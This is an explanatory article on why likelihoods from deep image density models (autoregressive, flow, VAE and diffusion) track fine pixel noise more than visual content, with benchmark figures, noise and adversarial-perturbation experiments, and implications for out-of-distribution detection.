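# Why deep image density models assign likelihoods that do not track visual content

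## How a density model gives an image a score

A density model is a statistical model, today usually a deep neural network, that assigns a probability or probability density to every possible input. When the input is an image, the logarithm of that number is the image's log-likelihood, or score. Researchers train the model by raising the log-likelihood of the images in a training set. The trained model often fails to score images like those in the training set higher than other images, as one would naturally expect it to. Changes too small to see can change the score a lot, and unfamiliar datasets can score higher than the training data.

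### From pixels to bits per dimension

An 8-bit colour image is a list of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Much of the work in this field uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, each of which is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. There are 256^3,072, or 2^24,576, possible lists of this length, and almost all of them look like television static. A density model spreads a total probability of one over all of these lists.

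The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that maximize the average of log p(x) over the training images (Li and Kluger, 2022, *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*). The objective contains only the probability of each image's exact list of numbers, with no term for objects, shapes or anything else a viewer would name. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) accordingly describes maximum likelihood as inherently sensitive to fine detail and to the exact values of single pixels.

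Whole images have absurdly small probabilities, so the field reports bits per dimension. The definition, which Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, apply to the average over a test set, is

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of colour values. Lower means more probable. A model that treats every possible CIFAR-10 image as equally likely scores exactly 8, and a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 2^−9,216. Small differences in this unit hide enormous ratios: an image at 3.0 bits per dimension is about 10^92 times as probable as one at 3.1.

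Bits per dimension also measure file size. An ideal code gives an outcome of probability P a codeword of −log₂ P bits, so a good density model is a good compressor. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain that the negative log-likelihood, in base 2, is the average number of bits that lossless compression needs with a code built for the model. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,152 bytes instead of 3,072 uncompressed. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, built a working compressor from a model that scores 2.35 bits per dimension. In practice it needed 2.37, compared with 4.14 for FLIF, a conventional lossless image format.

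### Entropy, KL divergence and what the average contains

Let p be the true distribution of the images and q the model. Two quantities from information theory describe the average code length:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The first is the entropy of p, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for a sample from it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra bits that a code built for q costs on average when the data come from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Adding the two sums cancels the terms in log p and leaves the model's average code length:

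−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss. A code that assumes a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, and the extra 0.189 bits is the KL divergence.

Nobody knows H(p) for photographs, so we can't tell how much of a model's 3 bits per dimension is unavoidable entropy and how much comes from poor fit. We can still compare models on the same data because the entropy cancels, but it generally doesn't cancel between datasets. If images come from another source r, their average negative log-likelihood under the model is H(r) + KL(r‖q), and only the second term measures how badly the model fits them.

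### Why an invisible bit costs as much as a visible one

The colour value 181 is 10110101 in binary. Flipping the first bit changes it to 53, a very different shade, while flipping the last changes it to 180, which no viewer would notice. An 8-bit image therefore splits into eight layers, called bit-planes, that affect its appearance by very different amounts. *LOTA* (2025), a method for spotting AI-generated images, uses the lowest three planes to represent the image's noise.

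The likelihood does not weight bits by their position. The probability of an eight-bit colour value is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Any bit that the model can predict no better than a coin toss adds exactly 1 bit to the total. If the lowest bit plane is pure noise, it adds 3,072 bits per CIFAR-10 image, a third of the total at 3 bits per dimension. Identifying which of CIFAR-10's ten classes an image belongs to takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or about 0.001 bits per dimension, so identifying every image's class perfectly would barely change a model's score.

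Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) divides the code for a CIFAR-10 image into two parts. The first, 1.78 bits per dimension, describes the image up to a typical error of 0.95 grey levels out of 255. The second, 1.97 bits per dimension, corrects that error, so more than half of the code describes differences that nobody can see. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) supplied class labels to their model, but its best score did not improve. It was 2.94 with labels and 2.92 without. They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible, but labels could hardly have improved the score anyway.

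### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model puts the colour values in a fixed order, usually row by row, and predicts each from those before it. The chain rule of probability gives the score:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

This is an exact probability for the 8-bit image. The original PixelCNN, a convolutional network from 2016, outputs 256 separate probabilities for each colour value. Salimans and colleagues observed that such an output layer has to learn from scratch that 127 and 128 are neighbours. Their PixelCNN++ uses a mixture of smooth bell-shaped curves instead, and the probability of a value x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. For a single curve with centre μ and width s, that area is

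P(x) = σ((x + 0.5 − μ)/s) − σ((x − 0.5 − μ)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t).

If a prediction is centred on 100 with a width of 2, the value 100 scores 3.01 bits and the value 101 scores 3.10, so a miss by one level hardly changes the score. With a width of 0.2, the value 100 scores only 0.24 bits, but 101 scores 3.73. Narrow predictions give low scores in smooth regions of an image, but a miss by one level can raise those scores sharply.

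### Why continuous models need added noise

Most other families define a density over continuous values, and a density can exceed one, which causes a problem with whole-number data. Suppose a model of one colour value places an equal block of density on each of the 256 integers. If each block is one unit wide, the density at every integer is 1/256 and the score is 8 bits. If each block is 1/1,024 wide, the density rises to 4 and the score is −2 bits. The score improves without limit as the blocks narrow, even though the model has learned only that colour values are integers.

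Dequantization closes the loophole. Before scoring, one adds to each colour value a random number u between 0 and 1, so that the data fill the gaps between the integers and narrow spikes no longer pay. Theis and colleagues showed what the resulting number means. Let Q(x) be the density's total mass in the unit cube above the image x, which is a proper probability for that image. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

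average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

The score on noisy data is a lower bound on an honest log-likelihood, and the true code length can only be shorter.

*Closing the Dequantization Gap* (Nielsen and Winther, 2020) measured how loose the bound is by writing PixelCNN-type models as flows whose discrete probabilities remain computable. On CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ scored 2.924 bits per dimension with exact likelihoods and 3.112 with uniform noise, in the set-up closest to how people usually train flows. The difference of 0.19 is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this area report. Variational dequantization, which learns the shape of the noise, closes part of this gap.

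Two conventions affect the published numbers. Many models work on colour values rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 1/128 wide, and converting the likelihood back to the original scale adds log₂ 128 = 7 bits per dimension. The formula in *StAD* (2026), a method for fast likelihood computation, includes an offset for such conversions. Some recent flows also replace the small uniform noise with stronger Gaussian noise because it improves their samples. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* that the likelihood is then that of the noisy images, not the clean ones.

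### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image to a point z of the same dimension, trained so that the mapped images follow a simple distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the density:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J|

The latent term, log p_z(f(x)), is the log density of the mapped point under the Gaussian. The volume term contains the determinant of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of f, and measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching raises the density because a small neighbourhood of images then maps to a larger share of the Gaussian.

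A general 3,072 × 3,072 determinant is expensive, so designers choose layers that make it easy. RealNVP and Glow, two flows that recur in the literature on this subject, use affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits the values into two halves, a and b. It leaves half a unchanged and feeds it to a small network, which outputs a shift μ and a scale σ for each value in half b (here σ is a width and no longer the logistic function). The layer then computes

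z_a = x_a,  z_b = (x_b − μ(x_a)) / σ(x_a)

This layer is easy to invert because x_a is still available to recompute μ and σ. The Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, and the volume term is minus the sum of the log σ values. Later layers swap the roles of the halves. Reordering the values between layers doesn't change volumes, so, as Chen and colleagues note, it adds nothing to the likelihood.

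Suppose this layer is the last, one value in half b is x_b = 103, and the network outputs μ = 101 and σ = 2. Then z_b = 1. The standard Gaussian density at 1 contributes −2.05 bits to the latent term, and the scale contributes −log₂ 2 = −1 bit to the volume term, so the value adds −3.05 bits to the log-likelihood. With σ = 0.5, the volume term rises to +1, but z_b becomes 4 and the latent term drops to −12.87, for a total of −11.87. If x_b were exactly 101, the total would be −0.33 with σ = 0.5 and −2.33 with σ = 2. As in the autoregressive case, a small σ raises the log-likelihood only where the network predicts neighbouring values to within a fraction of a grey level or so.

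### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image x arises from a hidden code z. Its probability is then an integral over all codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, which is intractable for a deep network. Training therefore adds a second network, the encoder q(z|x), which proposes codes likely to have produced x, and uses the bound

log p(x) ≥ average over q of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

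The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the information in the code. The gap between the log-likelihood and this lower bound is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of codes given the image. A VAE can therefore give an image a low score because the encoder is poor or because the image is improbable.

Diffusion models start from the opposite end. They add noise to an image in many steps until only noise remains, and they train a network to undo each step. One score comes from a variational bound like the VAE's, with the successive noisy images in the role of the code. The other comes from the probability-flow equation, which Li and colleagues write as

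dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)

Here f and g describe the noising process (f is now a drift, not a flow's mapping), and the trained network provides the gradient of the log-density. Solving the equation from an image to pure noise gives an invertible map, so the diffusion model is a flow with infinitely many small layers. Its log-likelihood is the log-density of the endpoint plus the log change in volume accumulated along the path.

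The two routes usually give similar scores. *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* (2023) reports 2.59 bits per dimension for one model on CIFAR-10 by either route, and 2.55 after tightening the second with 20 random samples per image. The volume term takes enough computation that people approximate it. *StAD* compares a learned shortcut with the usual random estimator and finds average differences of about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on 32 × 32 ImageNet, which vary somewhat from image to image. Score differences of that size between two individual images call for caution.

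### Current records, and how far to trust them

Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 have fallen from 4.48 for NICE, a 2014 flow, to 2.35 for the diffusion model of Li and colleagues. That was still the lowest figure in the comparison Shen and colleagues published in October 2025. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, Shen and colleagues report 2.91, against 3.81 for Glow. Results with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, form a separate group. In that group, *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) reports 2.42 for a diffusion model, and *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.43 for a VAE.

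| Family | How the score arises | Status of the number | CIFAR-10 example (bits per dimension) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | One conditional log-probability per colour value | Exact | PixelCNN++, 2.92 | Salimans and colleagues |
| Normalizing flow | Latent term plus volume term | Exact density, but a bound for the 8-bit image | Glow, 3.35 | Nielsen and Winther |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruction minus cost of the code | Bound | VAE with augmentation, 2.43 | *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* |
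| Diffusion | Variational bound or probability-flow equation | Bound or numerical estimate | Cascaded diffusion model, 2.35 | Li and colleagues |

These figures are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues, whose model reaches 2.94 on 64 × 64 ImageNet, label each entry in their comparison as a normalized likelihood, an upper bound or an estimate (theirs is an estimate). They also mark which models used mirrored training images and which used an anti-aliased version of the dataset, which smooths the photographs before shrinking them. Shen and colleagues list the same diffusion method at 3.69 bits per dimension on the original 32 × 32 ImageNet and at 3.44 on the anti-aliased version. The photographs show the same things in both versions, but changing how they are shrunk lowers the figure by a quarter of a bit per colour value, a larger improvement than most new architectures deliver.

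### Good scores and good pictures

Researchers have long known that a model can have a high likelihood and still produce poor images. Theis and colleagues showed this with a mixture that draws from an excellent model p one time in a hundred and otherwise from a useless model q that produces white noise. Ninety-nine percent of its samples are noise, but it gives every image x a density of at least 0.01 p(x). Its log-likelihood is therefore lower than that of p by at most log 100, which is 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm) or 6.64 bits. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, while good and bad models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a model that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise produces flawless samples but has a terrible likelihood on new images.

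Trained networks behave in a similar way to these examples. Salimans and colleagues restricted PixelCNN++ to a small window of neighbouring pixels and still reached 3.03 bits per dimension, although the samples lacked global structure. Li and colleagues trained their model once for likelihood and once, with a different architecture and weighting, for sample quality. The second version had a better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), 2.42 against 6.23. FID is the usual measure of sample quality; it compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The second version's likelihood was much worse, at 10.31 bits per dimension against 2.35. A model that gives every pixel value equal probability scores 8 bits.

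Likelihood can still be a good measure of compression, but a low average code length is only weak evidence that a model has captured what its training pictures show. Using the score to recognise unfamiliar pictures works only if the model has captured this content.

### Datasets and detection

A handful of datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10: 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels in colour.
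- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of digits on buildings, also 32 × 32.
- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 values per image.
- FashionMNIST: grey pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.
- CelebA: faces of celebrities, with 162,770 training images, often at 64 × 64 pixels.
- ImageNet at 64 × 64: shrunken copies of a very large and varied photograph collection, with 12,288 colour values each.

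Typical scores differ widely between datasets. With the same modelling method, *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) reports 0.61 bits per dimension for MNIST, 1.23 for FashionMNIST and 3.11 for CIFAR-10. Most of an MNIST image is plain black background, which takes almost no bits to encode.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The simplest likelihood-based method is to train a density model on the in-distribution images and flag any input whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. The threshold might be the value that 95% of held-out images from the same source exceed. Researchers test the method on pairs of datasets with the same image format, such as CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the OOD data.

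Since the threshold is arbitrary, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. For example, suppose three in-distribution images score 2.9, 3.2 and 3.6 bits per dimension, and two OOD images score 3.0 and 3.8. The OOD image scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the model usually scores OOD images as more probable than new in-distribution images.

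## How far invisible changes to an image move its likelihood

Li and Kluger tested how much a score depends on invisible detail by altering only that detail and scoring the image again. They used the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows. Their noise raises or lowers each colour value by one step, with probability π/2 for each direction, and otherwise leaves it alone. At π = 0.5, a value of 100 becomes 99 or 101 with probability 1/4 each. At π = 1, every value changes. Even then, the noisy images are almost impossible to tell from the originals, so a score that tracked visible content would hardly change.

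### Results by model family

The table gives average bits per dimension for models trained on clean images. The last row is the version of NCPN, Li and Kluger's own network, that they trained by ordinary maximum likelihood. NCPN adds attention layers to PixelCNN++. "Rise" is the difference between π = 0 and π = 1.

| Model | Family | CIFAR-10 at π = 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Rise | ImageNet 64 at π = 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Rise |
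|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM | Diffusion | 2.49 / 3.75 / 3.97 | 1.48 | 3.40 / 3.76 / 3.88 | 0.48 |
| ScoreFlow | Diffusion | 2.90 / 3.82 / 3.99 | 1.09 | – | – |
| VDVAE | VAE | 2.84 / 3.90 / 4.10 | 1.26 | 3.52 / 3.66 / 3.82 | 0.30 |
| Flow++ | Flow | 3.09 / 3.86 / 4.08 | 0.99 | 3.69 / 3.82 / 3.99 | 0.30 |
| DenseFlow | Flow | 2.98 / 3.80 / 4.02 | 1.04 | 3.35 / 3.68 / 3.85 | 0.50 |
| PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 2.92 / 3.84 / 4.01 | 1.09 | 3.52 / 3.84 / 4.00 | 0.48 |
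| PixelSNAIL | Autoregressive | 2.85 / 3.83 / 3.99 | 1.14 | – | – |
| Sparse Transformer | Autoregressive | 2.80 / 3.82 / 3.98 | 1.18 | 3.44 / 3.73 / 3.89 | 0.45 |
| NCPN | Autoregressive | 2.91 / 3.83 / 3.99 | 1.08 | 3.49 / 3.68 / 3.88 | 0.39 |

For PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, a rise of 1.09 bits per dimension across 3,072 colour values adds about 3,348 bits per image. The ideal compressed file grows from 1,121 to 1,540 bytes, and the probability of the image falls by a factor of about 10^1,008. The rises on ImageNet 64 are smaller per dimension, but each image has four times as many colour values, so a rise of 0.48 bits per dimension adds almost 5,900 bits.

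Scores rise in every model family. On CIFAR-10, the clean scores range from 2.49 to 3.09, while the noisy scores at π = 1 range only from 3.97 to 4.10, so a model's rise is roughly 4 minus its clean score. The two flows rise least mainly because they start from the worst scores. Dequantization doesn't prevent their rise, because the noise it adds is smaller than one grey level and never carries a value to the next level.

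Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The figures for VDM, ScoreFlow and VDVAE are bounds on the likelihood, and noise may loosen the bound as well as lower the likelihood itself. For example, VDVAE scores better than PixelCNN++ on clean CIFAR-10 images but worse on noisy ones, possibly because its encoder gives a looser bound when the images are noisy. The ImageNet scores may also come from different versions of the dataset. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that papers often don't say which version they used.

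### Do recent gains lie in the least significant bit?

Autoregressive scores on CIFAR-10 improved by 0.12 bits per dimension from PixelCNN++ in 2017 to the Sparse Transformer in 2019, but the two models differ by only 0.02 on noisy images at π = 0.5. DenseFlow trails the Sparse Transformer by 0.18 on clean images and leads it by 0.02 on the noisy ones. Li and Kluger infer from these results that much of the field's recent progress consists of better modelling of the least significant bit, which has little effect on what a picture shows.

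It would be more accurate to say that the noise destroys detail on the scale of a grey level or two than to say that it destroys the lowest bit. At π = 0.5, half of the lowest bits flip at random, so the lowest bit plane, taken by itself, becomes random whatever the picture. But the noise also changes higher bits. A step from 127 to 128 turns 01111111 into 10000000 and flips all eight bits, and the average step flips about two. At π = 1, every value changes by exactly one (leaving aside values at the ends of the scale), so every lowest bit flips and the lowest plane becomes the negative of the original. All the randomness is then in the planes above it.

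The claim also fits ImageNet 64 less well than CIFAR-10. On ImageNet 64, the Sparse Transformer leads PixelCNN++ by 0.08 on clean images and by 0.11 at both noise levels. VDVAE ties with PixelCNN++ on clean images and leads it by 0.18 on noisy ones. The gap between the two flows does shrink with noise, from 0.34 to 0.14. So on this larger and more varied dataset, some of the progress remains when noise is added.

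Both datasets provide limited evidence here because the models are scoring images unlike those they trained on. A small gap between two models on noisy images may mean that they predict the coarser bits equally well, or that noise degrades the better model's predictions more. Training the same architectures on images without the lowest bit would be a better test.

### One network on three datasets

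Li and Kluger also trained NCPN on CelebA. They used the same architecture, with 73 million parameters, for each dataset and changed only the dropout rate (a setting that limits overfitting).

| Dataset | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 2.25 | 3.72 | 4.35 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 3.88 | 0.39 |

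The size of the rise here depends far more on the choice of images than on the choice of model. The rise for faces is more than five times the rise for ImageNet, while among the nine models on CIFAR-10, the largest rise is only one and a half times the smallest.

The noise even reverses the order of the datasets. A clean face takes 1.24 fewer bits per colour value to encode than a clean ImageNet picture, while a noisy face takes 0.47 more. Smooth skin and blurred backgrounds probably make the values in a portrait easy to predict from their neighbours, and one-level noise makes them harder to predict.

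### How much of the rise is entropy

It's tempting to read the rises as proof that the models are brittle. Part of each rise, however, is simply the cost of describing the noise. Let p_π be the distribution of the noisy images and q the model. Splitting each average code length into entropy and KL divergence, as before, gives

rise = [H(p_π) − H(p)] + [KL(p_π‖q) − KL(p‖q)]

The first bracket is the growth in entropy. It can't be negative, because independent noise never makes images more predictable on average, and it can't exceed the entropy of the noise. At π = 1, each value moves up or down with equal probability, so the noise has an entropy of 1 bit per dimension. At π = 0.5, each value moves down, stays the same or moves up with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which raises the entropy to 1.5 bits per dimension even though the values move less on average.

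Any part of a rise that entropy growth can't explain must come from the second bracket. At π = 1, that part is at least 0.09 bits per dimension for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and at least 1.10 for NCPN on CelebA. For VDM it is at least 0.48, though some of this may be slack in the bound. No rise on ImageNet 64 exceeds 0.50, so entropy growth alone could explain all of them. It could also explain every rise at π = 0.5, including the 1.47 for CelebA.

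A later result gives a tighter limit for CIFAR-10. The compressor of Li and colleagues stores clean images at 2.37 bits per dimension. One could therefore encode a noisy image at π = 1 in 3.37 bits per dimension, by sending the clean image and then one more bit per value for the direction of the step. PixelCNN++ scores 4.01 on the noisy images, so its KL divergence on them is at least 0.64 bits per dimension. Most of that gap is already present on clean images, where the same comparison gives at least 0.55. The best noisy score that Li and Kluger report is 3.91, from a version of NCPN that also trained on noisy copies, and it is still 0.54 bits per dimension above the limit.

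But a growing KL divergence does not show that a model is poor either. If q equals p, the divergence is zero on clean images and positive on noisy ones, because noisy images come from a different distribution. Suppose the data consist only of plain grey squares, with 3,072 identical values each and all 256 shades equally common. The perfect model gives each square a probability of 1/256 and every other image a probability of zero. One-level noise then raises the perfect model's score to infinity.

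### Why predictable pixels carry the penalty

The grey squares are an extreme case of something that happens pixel by pixel. Suppose a model predicts a colour value x with a Gaussian curve that has mean μ and standard deviation s, in grey levels. Moving x by n changes its cost by

[(x + n − μ)² − (x − μ)²] / (2 s² ln 2) bits

The terms in (x − μ) have opposite signs for n = +1 and n = −1, so they cancel on average, leaving 1/(2 s² ln 2), or about 0.72/s² bits.

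| Spread s (grey levels) | Cost of the clean value (bits) | Extra cost of a one-level step (bits) | Part due to entropy growth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 5.37 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |

The last column applies when the clean pixel values scatter around μ with standard deviation s, as the model predicts. The noise barely raises the negative log-likelihood of a pixel in rough texture, where s is 10 levels. The increase is a hundred times larger for a pixel in a smooth patch of sky, and about a third of that increase is KL divergence.

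Noise in the neighbouring pixels lowers the likelihood further. If the model predicts each value by copying its left-hand neighbour, the noise changes both the value and the prediction. The squared error then grows by 2 on average instead of 1, and the log-likelihood falls by an average of 1.44/s² bits per value.

If every value in an image had the same spread s, a clean score of 2.25 bits would imply s ≈ 1.15, and one-level noise would add 0.54 bits. The corresponding estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 64 are 0.22 and 0.10 bits. These estimates rank the three datasets correctly, but the measured rises are four to five times as large. Noise in neighbouring values might account for a factor of two. Differences in spread can explain much of the rest, because an average of 1/s² depends mostly on the smallest values of s. In the earlier PixelCNN++ example, with a width of 0.2, a miss by one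 level raised the negative log-likelihood of a value from 0.24 to 3.73 bits. If 30% of values were that predictable, they alone would add 1.05 bits per dimension.

### Are the models brittle?

Li and Kluger give three reasons for treating the rises as a defect. The first is their point about recent gains and the least significant bit. The second is that noise is natural, so a model that handles noise badly must fit natural images badly, especially in the ways that matter to people. The third supports the second and is based on human vision. People judge generated images by eye, or with measures that resemble human vision, on the assumption that a person's implicit model of images is close to the true distribution. People can barely tell the noisy images from the clean ones, so a density model that gives them very different scores must differ from the human model, and therefore from the true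 distribution.

Research on hidden messages suggests that human vision is not a good guide to the true distribution of images at the level of single grey steps. LSB matching, a standard way of hiding data in a photograph, randomly moves a pixel up or down by one whenever its lowest bit differs from the message bit. A message with one bit per pixel changes about half of the pixels, which is equivalent to the noise at π = 0.5. In *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding*, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2013) detect such messages in greyscale photographs without a deep density model. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, and the random steps disturb these correlations. An earlier method that they compare with theirs was wrong in only 17% of cases when the message filled a quarter of the available space, which changes about one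 pixel in eight. A density model that scores the noisy images lower has therefore picked up a real statistical difference.

Their detector adds a random message to the image under test and counts patterns of pixel differences before and after. The counts change more if the photograph was previously untouched. Likelihoods also change less when noise is added to an already noisy image. If each noisy value affected the score independently, the rise would be proportional to π, and half of it would appear by π = 0.5. For PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, 0.92 of the 1.09-bit rise has appeared by then. Noisy neighbours probably lead the network to make wider predictions for the values that follow, so further noise would add fewer bits. That is sensible behaviour for a predictor, and hard to reconcile with the idea that the network simply breaks down.

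The score of a clean test photograph already reflects any noise the camera left in it. The test adds more noise, of a kind the photographs may not contain, so the fact that noise is natural doesn't settle the matter either.

The third reason that Li and Kluger give concerns sampling, and it is stronger. An autoregressive model generates an image one value at a time and can't revise earlier values. If it draws a value that is off by one level, it has to continue from a context slightly unlike any in its training data, and the errors can build up until the image is no longer coherent. High sensitivity to single steps makes this worse, whatever its cause. *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing* (2021) supports this explanation. Training PixelCNN++ on images with added Gaussian noise gave more realistic samples, although the full method had worse bits per dimension than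 the original.

### Newer models, image by image

Nobody seems to have repeated the one-level test on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest outside models in Li and Kluger's table date from 2021, and clean scores have improved since. If noisy scores on CIFAR-10 stayed near 4 bits per dimension, the score of a model as good as Li and colleagues' 2.37-bit compressor would rise by about 1.6 bits per dimension.

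The closest recent evidence comes from Guth and colleagues, who trained a network to give the log-probability of an image at any level of Gaussian noise. They tracked individual grayscale images from the 64 × 64 ImageNet test set as they increased the noise. An image's average log-probability stays flat at first, then starts to drop at a noise level that varies greatly between images.

An image's effective dimensionality, d_eff, is the squared error of the best possible denoiser divided by the variance of the noise. If a denoiser can remove almost all the noise, the image could plausibly vary in only a few directions, and d_eff is low. Each doubling of the noise's standard deviation lowers the average log-probability by d − d_eff bits, where d = 4,096 is the number of pixels. An image with d_eff = 3,900 loses 196 bits per doubling, and one with d_eff = 1,000 loses 3,096.

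On Guth and colleagues' scale, where colour values run from 0 to 1, one-level noise at π = 1 has a variance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is well inside the range of variances where they find almost every dimensionality from near zero to near 4,096, with the lowest values for the most probable images. Li and Kluger's averages therefore probably hide large differences between images. However, the two experiments measure different things. Guth and colleagues score each noisy image under the density for its noise level, so the drops in likelihood they find don't come from applying a clean-image model to noisy images. They also warn that the rounding of colour values limits what their estimates can resolve at variances of around 10⁻⁵, close to that of one-level noise.

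### Perturbations that follow the gradient

Random noise is a mild test, because most random changes miss the directions to which a model is most sensitive. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, searched for those directions in two flows, Glow and RealNVP. They took the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image, moved every colour value a small step in the direction that lowered the likelihood, and repeated this several times. After each step they limited the total change in each value to ε grey levels.

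| Largest change ε | Glow on CIFAR-10 | Glow on LSUN bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

With ε = 1, no pixel value changes by more than it does in the one-level noise test, but Glow's score on CIFAR-10 rises by 2.9 bits per dimension, about three times the increase from random steps for the flows in Li and Kluger's table. At ε = 2, Glow's score is far worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a model that treats all images as equally likely. Chosen and random changes also differ in their effect on a single model: RealNVP's score on CelebA rises from 2.9 to 5.8 with uniform noise, and to 24.9 after 50 steps along the gradient with ε = 8.

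Pope and colleagues explain the effect with a linear flow, whose density is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix K. Its log-likelihood contains the term −½ (x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ). For an image at the mean, the change of length ε that lowers the likelihood most is along the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue λ, the direction in which the data vary least. This change lowers the log-likelihood by 0.72 ε²/λ bits, which is the single-pixel formula with λ in place of s².

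The invisible changes that most affect a photograph's likelihood tend to be fine patterns that raise some pixels and lower their neighbours. If two neighbouring pixels have standard deviations of 60 and a correlation of 0.99, raising both by one level reduces the log-likelihood by 0.0002 bits, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it by 0.04 bits, about 200 times as much. For the same reason, large visible changes can have very little effect. Guth and colleagues found that making a whole image brighter or darker hardly affects its log-probability.

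The linear theory applies to perfect models too, so it doesn't show that Glow is defective. But it can't account for the largest numbers in the table. Uniform dequantization noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so a Gaussian fitted to dequantized images can't have a smaller eigenvalue than that. With ε = 8 this limits the loss for a typical image to roughly 600 bits per dimension, but Glow loses two million on average. If all of that falls in the latent term, a typical coordinate of the mapped image lies more than 1,600 standard deviations from the centre of the latent Gaussian. Presumably the coupling layers amplify one another's errors, since each divides by scales computed from values that the previous layer has already distorted. Unlike the random test, this result is good evidence of a fault in the trained network. The effect varies widely between images, and a picture of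 a frog that Pope and colleagues show rose from 1.6 to only 150 bits per dimension at the same ε.

Training on perturbed images reduces this sensitivity but worsens the score on clean images. Training Glow on equal shares of clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images lowered its score at ε = 1 from 6.3 to 4.7 and at ε = 8 to 5.9, while the clean score worsened from 3.4 to 3.6. With perturbed images alone, the clean score worsened to 4.7. Pope and colleagues prove that, for a spherical Gaussian, this kind of training leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance. In the single-pixel example, widening a correct prediction from s = 1 to s = 2 reduces the penalty for a one-level step from 0.72 to 0.18 bits but adds 0.46 bits to every clean value.

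### Sensitivity as a detector

*PixelDefend* (2017) uses this sensitivity to defend against adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. It reports that PixelCNN's likelihoods respond strongly to such changes, across many methods of producing them, even though people can hardly see them. The paper turns the likelihood into a statistical test, with an exact p-value, of whether an image comes from the training distribution. It also describes moving a suspicious image back towards a region of high probability before the classifier receives it, which made the attacks much less harmful without any change to the classifier.

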